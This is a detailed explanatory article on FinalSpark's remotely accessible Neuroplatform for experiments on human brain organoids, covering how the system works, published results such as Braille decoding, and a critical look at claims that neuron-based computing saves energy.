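# The FinalSpark Neuroplatform: remote experiments on human brain organoids, the energy claim and the ethics

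## How the remote laboratory works

FinalSpark is a company in Vevey, Switzerland, that keeps small clusters of living human neurons on electrodes and lets researchers stimulate and record them over the internet. Fred Jordan and Martin Kutter founded it in 2014 and first funded it with money from their previous start-up, according to Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons* (2024). They want to build a processor for artificial intelligence out of neurons instead of transistors. FinalSpark (2023) calls this a "bioprocessor" on its home page and says it wants one because of the energy that digital chips use. The bioprocessor is still a goal, but the company already runs a laboratory, the Neuroplatform, which it opened to the public in May 2024.

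The clusters are brain organoids, small three-dimensional balls of neurons and supporting cells grown from stem cells. FinalSpark's are about half a millimetre wide and, according to Scientific American, contain 10,000 neurons each (a human brain has about 86 billion). When a neuron fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse called a spike. An electrode close to the cell can detect the spike, and a small current through the same electrode can trigger one. Wetware computing is the attempt to process information with living cells, here by using electrodes to stimulate neurons and record their spikes. Researchers who hope to make brain organoids learn and compute call their programme organoid intelligence.

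### Why neurons are hard to program

Jordan, Kutter and colleagues (2024), in *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing*, explain the difficulty by comparing an organoid with an artificial neural network, the kind of software behind current AI. They write both as

O = T(I, S)

where I is the input, O the output, S the full set of internal parameters, and T the transfer function, the rule that turns an input into an output for given parameters. To program the network is to find an S that brings O as close as possible to the output E that the programmer wants. A loss L = f(E, O) measures the gap and is zero when O equals E.

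In an artificial network, S is a list of numbers in a computer's memory. Training software can calculate how changing any one of them would affect the loss, then overwrite that number. The equation also holds for an organoid, but almost none of this procedure can be used. In an organoid, S is something like the strength and layout of the connections among thousands of cells, which nobody can set one by one. T is unknown and changes over time, so the same stimulus may produce different responses from one week to the next.

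That leaves I, plus some control over the chemistry of the surrounding fluid, to the experimenter, who has to find patterns of stimulation that change S in a useful way without being able to observe S. There is no general method for this, and Jordan and colleagues expect the search to take a great many experiments, some lasting days or months. Some experiments can run as an open loop, in which the stimulation does not depend on the organoid's response. Others need a closed loop, in which the response determines the next stimulation, so the software has to read the neurons' activity and act on it immediately. The company built the Neuroplatform to meet both needs with automated equipment that many groups can share.

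### From stem cell to electrode

An organoid starts as neural stem cells, which are made from induced pluripotent stem cells. These are adult cells reprogrammed so that they can become other cell types, including neurons. Technicians thaw the neural stem cells, let them multiply, and put 250,000 in each well of a plate on a shaker. After a week the cells have formed small spheres. Two growth media, used in turn, then steer them towards becoming neurons, along with astrocytes and oligodendrocytes, which support and insulate neurons. At 12 weeks the organoids contain many branched neurons and are mature enough to go on the electrodes. They express genes typical of the forebrain, so Jordan and colleagues call them forebrain organoids. In a 2025 newsletter FinalSpark reported that it no longer needed ready-made neural stem cells and could start from pluripotent cells, which should let it grow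 organoids that resemble other brain regions.

A technician uses a pipette to move each organoid onto a multi-electrode array, a plate of electrodes that stimulates the tissue and records its electrical activity, then adjusts the organoid's position with forceps. The platform in the 2024 paper has four arrays, each holding four organoids with eight electrodes apiece, for a total of 16 organoids and 128 electrodes. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, which a University of Bristol team published in October 2026, gives the spacing between electrodes as 200 micrometres. Eight electrodes at that spacing sample only a few points among an organoid's 10,000 neurons and presumably miss most of the activity between them.

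The organoids rest on a permeable membrane while nutrient fluid flows underneath through a 170-microlitre chamber, and surface tension pulls a thin film of fluid over the organoids. Jordan and colleagues prefer this arrangement to submerging them because they come loose from the electrodes less often. A pump circulates the fluid at 15 microlitres a minute, enough to renew the chamber's contents about every 11 minutes. A second set of pumps replaces 2 millilitres of fluid without anyone opening the incubator, every 24 hours according to the paper's text or every 48 according to one of its captions.

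A 12.3-megapixel camera below each array photographs the tissue. Its images can show dying cells, contamination, or an organoid that the flow has moved. The fluid contains a dye that responds to acidity, so a change in colour indicates a change in the fluid's chemistry. Software checks the images for bubbles and overflows and alerts the operator on site.

Experimenters can use chemical as well as electrical inputs. They first add a "caged" molecule to the fluid, such as dopamine bound to a chemical group that keeps it inactive. An optical fibre then shines ultraviolet light into the chamber, freeing the dopamine at a chosen moment. FinalSpark's idea is to use the dopamine as a reward when the neurons respond in the desired way.

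### What counts as a spike

The electronics measure the voltage on every electrode 30,000 times a second, day and night. Keeping all of that would fill disks very quickly, so the software saves only the moments that look like spikes. It computes the standard deviation σ of the signal over stretches of 30 milliseconds, takes the median of 101 consecutive values (about three seconds of signal), and multiplies by six:

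threshold = 6 × median(σ₁, …, σ₁₀₁)

When the voltage crosses this threshold, the software stores 3 milliseconds of signal, from 1 millisecond before the crossing to 2 milliseconds after it. The threshold uses a median because it is supposed to follow the background noise, and a few large spikes would inflate an average.

FinalSpark warns in its user tutorial, *System basics and stimulating organoids*, that σ can increase during bursts of activity or during stimulation. This raises the threshold, so the system registers fewer spikes at the moments an experimenter is likely to care about. Users can freeze the threshold while their experiment runs.

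A threshold crossing also does not prove that a neuron fired. FinalSpark's *Best Practices* tells users to overlay the stored waveforms, because spikes from a single neuron have nearly the same shape every time, while noise varies. Identical "spikes" on all electrodes at once may come from the equipment.

### A session from a distance

A user on the shared plan books a time slot and connects to a Python notebook, a document in which code runs piece by piece. FinalSpark supplies a token, a short string of characters that shows which electrodes the user may use and lets the system check that nobody else's experiment is running.

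Next the user describes a pulse. By default it has two phases of opposite polarity, each of 1 microampere for 100 microseconds, on one chosen electrode. Current times duration should be the same for both phases, because balanced pulses prolong the life of the organoid and the electrode. The notebook takes ten seconds to send this description to the stimulation hardware. Each pulse belongs to one of 16 numbered triggers, and current reaches the neurons only when the program sends that trigger.

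An upload takes ten seconds and each electrode holds only one pulse description at a time, so a fast closed loop cannot change the design of its pulses as it runs. It can vary when it fires and which of the prepared triggers it uses, but it has to pause for any other change.

To measure the response, the user sets the software to start counting spikes when a given trigger is sent. The count runs for 200 milliseconds but excludes the first 10, because the pulse itself leaves an electrical trace that can be mistaken for a spike. The sample program in FinalSpark's *Closed-loop* fires a 2-microampere pulse and reads the count, then sends a second trigger without a pulse and counts again, repeating this sequence ten times. The count without a pulse provides a baseline, since organoids also fire spontaneously. The loop closes once the program uses the count to choose its next step. At the end,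 the code disables the pulses and releases the platform for the next user.

Most of the work may come before any of this, in finding a pulse that has an effect. Only certain combinations of electrode, current, duration and polarity evoke spikes in a given organoid. Jordan and colleagues describe a search through 342 combinations, in which the program, at random, either stimulated the organoid or only recorded from it every quarter of a second. They then scored each combination by the difference between evoked and spontaneous spike counts relative to their spread. FinalSpark now offers a tool for such searches.

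People without an account can watch the activity of four arrays, which FinalSpark streams on its website. The company's *Recording live data* provides free code for saving the stream at an eighth of the full sampling rate.

### Access and prices

In 2023, before the public launch, 36 academic groups proposed projects and FinalSpark gave eight of them free access. In a press release of 15 May 2024, FinalSpark announced round-the-clock access to 16 organoids and free use for nine institutions. It added a paid plan within months. Tom's Hardware's *Human brain organoid bioprocessors now available to rent for $500 per month* reported that the price was $500 a month per academic user for access to four shared organoids, and that selected projects were still free.

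The price has since gone up. In a May 2026 copy of *Instant access to human neurons*, the page where researchers apply, FinalSpark quoted universities at least $1,000 a month plus a $1,000 set-up fee. Selected projects remained free, and companies had to ask for a quote. By late November 2026, FinalSpark listed two plans on that page without prices: four shared organoids for a single user, or four dedicated organoids for a team. The May price seems to be the last one made public.

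Dedicated customers also get newer software. The shared system counts spikes over a fixed 200 milliseconds, while the version described in FinalSpark's *NeuroPlatform Version 2* lets the user choose the interval. Its sample code calls up a camera on an array numbered five, which suggests that the company has added to the original four, though it has published no current total. In 2024, access was limited by a shortage of places on electrodes. Jordan and colleagues could accommodate only seven of the 32 outside groups that had asked, and could run a closed loop on only one organoid at a time. The company had plenty of organoids, and Jordan told Scientific American that it housed between 2,000 and 3,000. FinalSpark's recent *News & Articles* listing describes an expansion of its cell culture laboratory.

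The archive of recordings has grown faster than the known hardware. In 2024 it held 18 terabytes, with more than 20 billion individual spikes. FinalSpark now says the archive exceeds 30 terabytes and is free to researchers.

### Was it the first?

The 2024 press release's claim that the Neuroplatform was "the first-ever online platform" for remote experiments on biological neurons in vitro (outside a body) is hard to defend if taken literally. Five months earlier, *Internet-Connected Cortical Organoids for Project-Based Stem Cell and Neuroscience Education* (Elliott, Schweiger and colleagues, 2023) had described something very close to it. At the University of California, Santa Cruz, 24 students in a mathematics course worked in groups to write stimulation programs for living brain organoids, using three simple commands to stimulate, wait and end a sequence. The organoids sat on an array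 with about 26,000 electrodes. Each experiment had five minutes of baseline recording, five of stimulation and fifteen of recording afterwards, and the students watched live. The same laboratory had already built a system that let users record from electrode arrays remotely.

The Santa Cruz organoids came from mouse cells rather than human cells. A teaching assistant presented the experiments to the class over Zoom, whereas a FinalSpark user can run the equipment alone at any hour. It is unclear which project gave outsiders access first, since FinalSpark's academic groups also began in 2023.

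Cultured neurons had been connected to the internet before the Neuroplatform. *Closed-Loop, Multichannel Experimentation Using the Open-Source NeuroRighter Electrophysiology Platform* (Newman, Zeller-Townson and colleagues, 2013) describes an art project in which a flat culture of neurons in Atlanta controlled 32 robots in a distant gallery over the internet. This was one team's installation, not a service.

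In their paper, Jordan and colleagues claim less than the press release does. They cite the Santa Cruz work among similar open platforms and write only that they know of none dedicated to biocomputing. Jordan told Scientific American that "we are the only ones in the world doing this," referring to a platform that anyone can rent. Both narrower claims look reasonable for 2024, but the rental claim no longer holds. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, also covers Cortical Labs' CL-1, another commercial system of living neurons with cloud access.

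### Ageing and drift

The first organoids lived only a few hours on the electrodes. Improvements, mainly to the fluid system, extended this to as much as 100 days "in best cases", according to Jordan and colleagues. (Scientific American gives 100 days as the average, which is probably a misunderstanding.) The paper's other numbers suggest that the typical stay was much shorter. The team replaced the organoids on an array more than 250 times in four years. Even if all four arrays ran the whole time, each set stayed about 23 days on average, although this figure includes the early failures and perhaps some organoids that the team removed while they were still healthy.

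In its 2025 newsletter, FinalSpark reported a record lifespan of seven months on electrodes, up from three, but gave no average. Organoids last far longer off the electrodes. FinalSpark keeps them alive for years on its shakers, and *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026), from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reports that an NIH-funded team sustained brain organoids for nearly six years. The shorter lifespan on electrodes therefore seems to come from conditions on the array, and better engineering may extend it further.

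An organoid changes as it ages, so the T in the formula shifts. Activity is often unstable in the first hours after transfer, and later it tends to decline with or without experiments. The smallest current that evokes a spike also rises with age. Jordan and colleagues suspect that supporting cells grow around the electrodes and impede the current. A pulse that worked in the first month may therefore fail in the third, even if the neurons haven't learned or forgotten anything.

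Differences between batches are another problem. FinalSpark advises users to record each organoid's age and identity, leave a few seconds between bursts of stimulation, include a control in every protocol, and repeat the experiment on several organoids. The shared plan provides four organoids at a time.

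## What the company and universities have found with it

Organoids change by themselves, so one that behaves differently after stimulation might have done so anyway. This makes it harder to interpret the three demonstrations in the 2024 paper by Jordan and colleagues, who offered them mainly as examples of what the equipment can do.

### The company's demonstrations

In one, the team tried to move an organoid's centre of activity, a point that summarises where the spikes are coming from:

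C = Σ Fₖ · (Xₖ, Yₖ) / Σ Fₖ

Both sums run over the eight electrodes. Fₖ is the number of spikes on electrode k in half a second, and (Xₖ, Yₖ) is that electrode's position. This is the formula for a centre of mass, with spike counts in place of masses. If a single electrode recorded every spike, C would lie on that electrode.

The team measured C 100 times while the organoid fired spontaneously. They then stimulated one electrode 20 times a second for half a second, waited a second, and took another 100 measurements. The average position of C had moved, and three of the eight electrodes recorded less firing than before. Using only the position of C, a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, correctly classified 191 of the 200 measurements (95.5%) as coming before or after the stimulation.

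Jordan and colleagues take the shift as a sign that an organoid can hold information in its state. But they describe no sham run, in which the program pauses for half a second without stimulating, then resumes measuring. All the "before" measurements seem to have come earlier than all the "after" ones, so a slow drift could also have caused the shift. Each set of 100 covers less than a minute of activity, too short to show a lasting memory. Jordan later made a stronger claim in Communications of the ACM's *Could Biocomputers Revolutionize Scientific Research?*, describing getting a network to store one bit of information for a few hours, but the article gives no data for this.

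The search through 342 combinations of electrode and pulse settings deals with drift much better. Because the program chose at random when to stimulate, a slow change in the organoid would affect the counts with and without stimulation equally. Jordan and colleagues show one combination that reliably evoked spikes. Their formula for scoring the combinations is

m = (μr − μs) / max(σr, σs)

where μr is the average spike count without stimulation, μs the average after it, and σr and σs the corresponding standard deviations. As printed, this gives the highest score to a pulse that silences the neurons, so the two averages have presumably changed places. There is also some luck in picking the best of 342 combinations after 15 seconds of data on each, and a user would do well to test the winner again. Still, the basic result that the right pulse makes these neurons fire looks solid.

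The team also tried dopamine as a reward. They put caged dopamine into the fluid and had the program send the same 4-microampere pulse to each of the eight electrodes in turn. Whenever the pulses evoked more spikes, the program switched on the ultraviolet light for 0.8 seconds to release dopamine. Over 240 steps in five hours, the number of evoked spikes generally rose.

Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that a single run cannot show that the dopamine caused the increase. Runs with light but no dopamine, or with dopamine at random moments, would help to settle this. The timing is also a problem, because dopamine released for one good response was probably still there during the next several, good or bad. There was a step every 75 seconds, but the pump takes about 11 minutes to renew the fluid in the chamber, and it recirculates the same fluid.

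### The university projects and later users

The 2024 paper lists eight university projects that FinalSpark had selected for free access:

| Group | Aim |
|---|---|
| Université Côte d'Azur | Study the functional connectivity of organoids (which parts tend to fire together) and how stimulation changes it |
| University of Michigan | Find stimulation that changes activity across a whole organoid |
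| Free University of Berlin | Use machine learning to read firing patterns and to search for training strategies that produce repeatable behaviour |
| University of Exeter | Store patterns of spikes and retrieve them, combining closed-loop experiments with mathematical models of synapses |
| Lancaster University Leipzig and University of York | Measure how well organoids work as "reservoirs", with environmental sensors in mind |
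| Oxford Brookes University | Study criticality, a state on the border between activity that dies out and activity that runs away |
| University of Bath | Test whether neurons connected to a virtual environment learn as the free energy principle predicts (a theory that brains act to reduce surprise) |
| University of Bristol | Stimulate organoids with data from an artificial touch sensor and interpret the output with machine learning |

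In reservoir computing, the network turns an input into a complicated response, and the experimenter trains only a simple program that reads the response.

Jordan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that four of the eight projects had produced some results. FinalSpark's *First Publication from a Neuroplatform User* (2025) confirms that the first paper from any user was a Bristol preprint in August 2025. Bristol still appears to be the only one of the eight with a published experiment.

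The number of groups that applied (32 or 36) and the number that were accepted (seven, eight or nine) differ between the paper and FinalSpark's launch press release, and also within the paper. The company may have counted at different dates, or counted selected projects in one place and active users in another, but neither source explains the difference.

More users have joined since. FinalSpark's application page includes statements from the Technical University of Munich and several small companies. Lobe Labs, one of the companies, credits the platform with "meaningful results in days instead of months" but doesn't describe the results. Myungson Chung of Hodoo, who used the data for a "virtual baby simulation", calls the outcomes limited and regrets the lack of meaningful data.

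Researchers can also use the recordings without stimulating anything. In *Multi-Objective Optimisation with Oscillatory Dynamics in Spontaneous and Decision Spiking Neural Networks*, Sethi, Faraz and Wong-Lin (2026) of Ulster University fitted a small computer model to spontaneous activity from the Neuroplatform. Their sample contained 13 neurons, six of which fired too rarely to use. In an hour's recording, the other seven had an average firing rate of 0.09 spikes a second and a rhythm of 0.195 cycles a second in their combined activity. To match these two figures, they built a network of seven simulated neurons and searched for settings with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates in each generation and varies them.

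The best model fired 0.14 times a second with a rhythm of 0.153 cycles. Sethi and colleagues call both values very close to their targets, but the firing rate is more than 50% above its target. The target for the rhythm may also be unreliable, because they computed it after averaging twelve five-minute stretches of the recording. Averaging would tend to cancel out a real rhythm unless it was in step across all twelve.

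FinalSpark's *Digital twins of brain organoids* (2026) presents this work as an important step towards digital twins, models that reproduce a system well enough to predict its behaviour. Sethi and colleagues also call their approach "digital twinning", but they have applied it only to an organoid's spontaneous activity and leave organoid computing to later work. Two averages from seven neurons are very little data for a digital twin, and the model has yet to predict an organoid's response to a stimulus.

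### Reading Braille through an organoid

The Bristol project is the most complete test so far of whether organoids on the platform can do something useful. In *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, Tianyi Liu, Hemma Philamore and Benjamin Ward-Cherrier describe a robot arm that slid a soft touch sensor across the 26 letters of a Braille board. A camera inside the sensor recorded each small change in brightness as the sensor's gel deformed. The arm touched every letter ten times at each of five depths, producing 1,300 recordings.

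An organoid on the Neuroplatform has only eight electrodes, so the team had to compress each recording considerably. They divided the sensor's surface into eight regions, assigned one electrode to each, and calculated four features for every region. Each feature then determined one setting of the electrical pulses:

| Feature of the touch | Pulse setting | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of brightness changes | Number of pulses | 4 to 10 |
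| Time from first to last change | Duration of each phase | 50 to 300 microseconds |
| Time of peak activity | Delay before the first pulse | 0 to 4,000 microseconds |
| Variation in activity over time | Current | 4 to 20 microamperes |

The team chose these ranges after testing how the organoids responded. Currents below 4 microamperes rarely evoked a spike, and the number of spikes rose almost linearly with the number of pulses. The delay had no visible effect on the spike count. The team kept it to represent timing, but it probably contributed little because the final measurement was a count over half a second.

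For each touch, the software stimulated the organoid and counted the spikes on each of eight electrodes from 10 to 510 milliseconds after the trigger. A support vector machine, an ordinary classifier that learns boundaries between categories from labelled examples, then predicted the letter from those eight counts alone. Guessing would be right 3.85% of the time. With single organoids, the classifier was right 57, 59, 62 and 67% of the time, or about 61% on average. With the counts from three organoids combined, 24 numbers in all, it was right 83% of the time.

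These are high scores for eight electrodes and a crude count of spikes. They show that the organoids responded differently to different letters, and consistently enough for a classifier to tell the letters apart. But the team also gave the same kind of classifier the pulse settings, with no organoid involved, and it identified 82% of the letters correctly.

The team trained the classifier but not the organoids, which received no feedback on whether an answer was right. The organoids also had no access to the Braille board except through the pulses. Whatever their spikes reveal about a letter must therefore already be in the stimulation. Information theory expresses this as the data processing inequality,

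I(letter; response) ≤ I(letter; stimulation)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Accuracy can still go up, because a classifier rarely extracts all the information available and a network may rearrange it into a form that is easier to separate. That is the hope behind reservoir computing. A gain of one percentage point, about 13 of the 1,300 recordings, is poor evidence that it happened here. Every single organoid did worse than the pulse settings, by 15 to 25 points.

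The inequality assumes that the response depends on the letter only through the pulses. This could fail if the team presented the letters in blocks, all the As and then all the Bs, because the organoid's drift over the run would help identify the letter. At one pattern a second, a run of 1,300 patterns takes about 22 minutes. The paper does not mention shuffling the letters.

The team suggests that three organoids did so much better than one because each transforms the same stimulus in a partly different way, so their responses complement one another. Averaging may also explain the improvement, since three noisy readings of the same signal are usually better than one. Sending every pattern to one organoid three times would help distinguish these explanations.

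### Does the organoid protect against noise?

The team's argument for including the organoids rests on a test with corrupted data. They picked half of the eight channels at random and disturbed the numbers in four different ways. The table gives the percentage of letters that the classifier still named correctly:

| Disturbance | Three organoids | Pulse settings only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 82 |
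| Gaussian noise (mostly small random errors) | 83 | 55 |
| Uniform noise (errors spread evenly over a range) | 82 | 67 |
| Missing values | 72 | 59 |
| Outliers (some values tripled) | 68 | 65 |

The organoid system did better every time, and the team concludes that the organoids are not a redundant step. But I don't think the two columns measure the same thing, and the difference matters for that conclusion.

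The team added noise to the organoids' spike counts after recording them, so the test cannot show whether living neurons filter noise out. For the comparison, they added noise to the pulse settings, which included a handful of pulses, a current and a delay of up to thousands of microseconds. These are different kinds of numbers from spike counts, so the same rule for adding noise may not affect both equally. The organoid system also had three readings of every touch, while the comparison had only one copy of the pulse settings. A fairer test would add noise to the settings first, send the resulting pulses to the organoids, and then compare the two classifiers. Another would give the comparison classifier three copies of the settings, with noise added separately to each.

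FinalSpark's announcement described the project as exploring whether organoids "can learn to recognise tactile information". Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier say the study should be read as one of encoding and decoding, and leave learning to future closed-loop experiments. The organoids processed information in the loose sense that they turned one pattern into another and kept the letters distinguishable, but it was the classifier that recognised the letters, and it performed about as well without the organoids. No published experiment has yet shown an organoid on the Neuroplatform getting better at a task.

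### Can organoids be trained at all?

The best evidence that organoids can learn comes from the University of California, Santa Cruz, where Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues trained mouse organoids to balance a virtual pole on a moving cart (*Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, a 2024 preprint of the study that Cell Reports published in 2026). They stimulated two neurons at a rate that depended on the pole's angle, and the firing of two others determined the push on the cart. An attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees. If the average of the last five attempts was worse than that of the last twenty, the software sent a short burst of training pulses to other neurons.

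Robbins and colleagues compared three conditions: no training pulses, pulses to five random neurons, and pulses to a pair selected by a reinforcement learning algorithm, which favoured pairs that had preceded improvement. They counted a 15-minute session as proficient if the organoid beat a demanding threshold based on random control. When they alternated the conditions, 2.3% of sessions without training pulses were proficient, compared with 4.4% with random pulses and 22.8% with algorithm-selected pulses. When they used algorithm-selected pulses in every session, 45.4% were proficient.

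UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* reports a result of 46% against 4.5%. If those figures correspond to the preprint's, the 46% comes from continuous training and the 4.5% from random pulses in the alternating experiments. The like-for-like difference is then about fivefold instead of tenfold, which is still large. That comparison is still weakened by a difference in the number of neurons, which was five in the random condition and two in the chosen condition.

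The software sent no training pulses while the organoid was balancing the pole, so the software could not steer the cart itself. UC Santa Cruz reports that performance returned to its starting level after 45 minutes of rest.

It is not known whether the method would work on the Neuroplatform. The Santa Cruz team could record up to 1,024 channels and look for neurons with strong direct connections, which predicted success. A FinalSpark user can choose from only eight electrodes per organoid.

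Repeated stimulation can also have the opposite effect. In *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids* (2026), Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues at the University of Southern Denmark stimulated two human organoids with ten pulses on each of days 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. They left a third organoid of the same age unstimulated until day 7, when it responded on 93% of the array's 4,096 electrodes, while the other two responded on 9.5% and 12%.

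The repeatedly stimulated organoids' first response on day 7 was still fairly close to that of day 1, but later responses in the same session were much weaker. Nadimi and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including neurons reducing their own sensitivity and damage from repeated bursts of activity.

With only three organoids, the result is easy to overread. One of the two stimulated organoids responded on 42%, 72%, 14%, 100% and finally 12% of the array over the five sessions, so its low value on the last day may be another swing. It responded on less than half the array even when first stimulated, so the 93% in the comparison organoid could partly reflect a difference between individuals. The pulses were also strong, at a nominal 100 microamperes, compared with at most 20 in the Bristol experiments.

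If weaker pulses have a similar effect, users on the Neuroplatform's shared plan would need to know an organoid's stimulation history, as well as its age, to interpret a change in its response. Other people may have already stimulated the organoid they get.

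## Does it save energy?

FinalSpark's main argument for computing with neurons is that they need very little electricity. In its launch announcement of May 2024, the company wrote that bioprocessors "consume a million times less power than traditional digital processors", although it had not yet built one. Jordan told Scientific American that the goal was artificial intelligence that uses 100,000 times less energy than it takes to train the leading models. Agarwal (2025), in *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*, cites a possible saving of "1 million to 10 billion times" and attributes it to research at Johns Hopkins University.

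The announcement is about power, but Jordan's goal is about energy. Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses energy, which is measured in joules or watt-hours. A low-power machine can still use a lot of energy if it takes a long time to finish the job.

### Where the million comes from

FinalSpark gives the likely basis for the claim on its home page. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the company credits Kwabena Boahen, a computer scientist at Stanford University, with an estimate that silicon would need 10 megawatts to match it:

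10,000,000 W ÷ 20 W = 500,000

The company may have rounded this up, or it may have used the top of Boahen's range. Discover's *The Power of Noise* gives 10 to 20 megawatts for a robot with a processor as smart as a human brain, and 20 megawatts makes the ratio exactly a million. Popular Science's *How Much Power Does The Human Brain Require To Operate?* repeated the 10-megawatt figure in November 2009, so the estimate describes silicon that is now at least 17 years old.

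Boahen was arguing for a better kind of silicon. His Neurogrid was an early neuromorphic system, whose chips imitate neurons and communicate in spikes. According to Discover, its million silicon neurons would need less than a watt. Scaled up to the brain's 86 billion neurons, that is less than 86 kilowatts, or less than 4,300 times what the brain uses. This comparison favors the chip, because silicon neurons are much simpler than living ones, but it shows that the ratio depends heavily on the kind of silicon used.

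The energy claim depends partly on a guess about how many operations a second the brain performs. *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025) compares the brain with Frontier, a supercomputer that performs 1.353 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second on 24.6 megawatts. Published estimates for the brain range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the brain would be between about a thousand and a million times more efficient than Frontier.

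The million-fold claim compares a whole adult brain, not an organoid, with a hypothetical computer. Nobody has shown that an organoid's 10,000 neurons do a proportional share of a brain's work, and Jordan and colleagues report no power measurement for any of their experiments. Feng Guo of Indiana University gives the same figure in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, but he also starts from the brain's 20 watts, so his statement adds no independent evidence.

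### The figures for AI

Jordan and colleagues contrast the brain's 20 watts with about 10 gigawatt-hours for training GPT-3, one of OpenAI's early language models. Their training figure is almost eight times the usual estimate. *Life-cycle assessment of biohybrid neural computing systems* (Anzà, Anzà and Magliaro, 2026) cites a 2021 calculation by Patterson and colleagues of 1.287 gigawatt-hours, and Talavera and Ulmann also use about 1.3.

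The comparison also sets the brain's power, which is a rate, against the total energy used to train a model. A brain that runs at 20 watts for twenty years uses 3.5 megawatt-hours. Training GPT-3 took about 370 times as much energy by the Patterson estimate, and about 2,900 times as much by the FinalSpark paper's figure. Training a language model is very different from growing up, so neither ratio means much, but both are far below the claimed factor of a million.

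The paper's other figure is for generating text. Jordan and colleagues start from a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generates about 100 billion words a day. They assume 1.5 tokens (word fragments) per word and apply an energy benchmark of 3 to 4 joules per token for LLaMA 65B, an early model from Meta. This gives 450 to 600 billion joules a day, or a steady 5 to 7 megawatts. On the same assumptions, a 300-word answer takes 1,350 to 1,800 joules. The estimate is rough because it applies a benchmark for one company's older model to another company's service, and it is a poor guide to the chatbots of 2026.

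### What one organoid might need

A sphere half a millimetre wide with the density of water weighs about 65 micrograms. Multiplying this by three published power densities gives very different answers:

| What the estimate includes | Power per kilogram | Power for one organoid |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue alone, at the human brain's rate | 14 W | 0.9 microwatts |
| Tissue with life support | 75 W | 5 microwatts |
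| Tissue with life support, electrodes and electronics | 1 MW | 65 milliwatts |

These are extrapolations. The lower two rows come from Magliaro and Ahluwalia's *To brain or not to brain organoids* (2023). For life support, they used a figure for cultivated meat, which also grows in warm, circulating fluid. Producing a kilogram takes about 200 megajoules over 30 days, an average of roughly 75 watts.

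The meat study modelled commercial-scale production in 2030, which is very different from running a laboratory. FinalSpark's stock of up to 3,000 organoids would weigh about 0.2 grams. At 75 watts per kilogram, keeping them all alive would take 15 milliwatts, which is too little to run an incubator. The Neuroplatform's ultraviolet lamp alone emits 260 milliwatts of light when it is on.

The electronics estimate starts from a recording probe that uses 36.5 milliwatts. Magliaro and Ahluwalia take this to be about a tenth of the total power that high-density recording needs, which implies about 0.37 watts. Dividing by the weight of their assumed organoid, 0.4 milligrams, gives roughly a megawatt per kilogram. But the electronics don't use less power when the organoid is smaller. A 65-microgram organoid on the same equipment would still need the full 0.37 watts, so the table's 65 milliwatts is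 probably too low. FinalSpark's arrays have only eight electrodes per organoid and might need less.

The Neuroplatform also has two incubators, shakers, pumps, cameras, a refrigerator for the nutrient fluid and several computers. Jordan and colleagues name the make of the incubators and the model of one processor, but give no wattages. No measurement of the whole system's energy use seems to be public.

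### A living computer with a power meter

Power measurements do exist for the CL1, a self-contained box in which human neurons grow on electrodes, with its own life support, recording equipment and computer. The Melbourne company Cortical Labs sells it and rents it out over the internet. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) reports 96,186 power readings collected from 67 units over two days. The median was 22.7 watts, and 98% of the readings were between 10.6 and 25.5 watts.

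This is close to the 25 to 30 watts the company usually quotes. Its chief executive, Hon Weng Chong, has also claimed that the CL1 needs less energy than a handheld calculator (Tom's Hardware, *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers*), but that could only be true of the cells.

Zhou and colleagues, who work at Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute, compare the 22.7 watts with 579 to 641 watts for a workstation with a graphics processor. The CL1 uses 25 to 28 times less power, but the workstation can do vastly more. They say nobody can yet make a fair efficiency comparison, because the computing capacity of neurons is still poorly understood.

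Power per neuron is easier to compare. Zhou and colleagues put about 200,000 neurons in a typical culture, so a CL1 uses about 0.1 milliwatts per neuron. The brain uses about 0.2 nanowatts, nearly 500,000 times less. Matching the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 430,000 CL1s:

430,000 × 22.7 W ≈ 9.8 MW

This is almost exactly Boahen's estimate for silicon. If a unit holds 800,000 neurons, the figure given by Scientific American, the total would be 2.4 megawatts. Nobody plans to build an artificial brain this way, but the calculation shows that life support and electronics offset much of the brain's energy advantage. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of physical neural computing, similarly describes the overhead of life support as offsetting the tissue's low power.

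In August 2026, Cortical Labs and its partners showed a rack of 20 CL1s in Singapore. The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* points out that they gave no benchmark and no figure for how much work the rack does per watt.

Zhou and colleagues compared their cultures with software on one matched task, steering a simulated agent towards food on a six-by-six grid. The 12 best culture configurations learned faster than a deep Q-network, a standard program that learns by trial and error. The program took at least four times as many episodes to equal the score that the cultures reached after five.

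The cultures needed less experience, but they did not necessarily use less energy. The program's network had a hidden layer of only eight units, so running more episodes would use very little extra energy. The cultures rested for two minutes between episodes. At 22.7 watts, a CL1 uses about 11,000 joules during the four rests alone, several times the energy used for the 300-word answer above. Zhou and colleagues did not measure the program's energy use, but on a task this small it would almost certainly be lower.

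### What should the comparison be?

Anzà and colleagues argue that researchers in the field have made their environmental claim before agreeing on how to test it. They know of no peer-reviewed life-cycle assessment of a complete system that computes with living neurons. Such an assessment adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Magliaro co-wrote both the new preprint and the 2023 estimate it repeats, so the two papers are not independent evidence on the power figures.

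A life-cycle assessment needs a functional unit, the unit of useful output for which it calculates environmental impact. For an image classifier, this could be one correct answer. Arithmetic operations don't work as a unit for neurons, and hours of operation would rate an idle organoid as highly as a busy one. Completed tasks are better, but the result depends on which task the researchers choose. Anzà and colleagues lean towards a combined measure, such as tasks completed per hour of life support.

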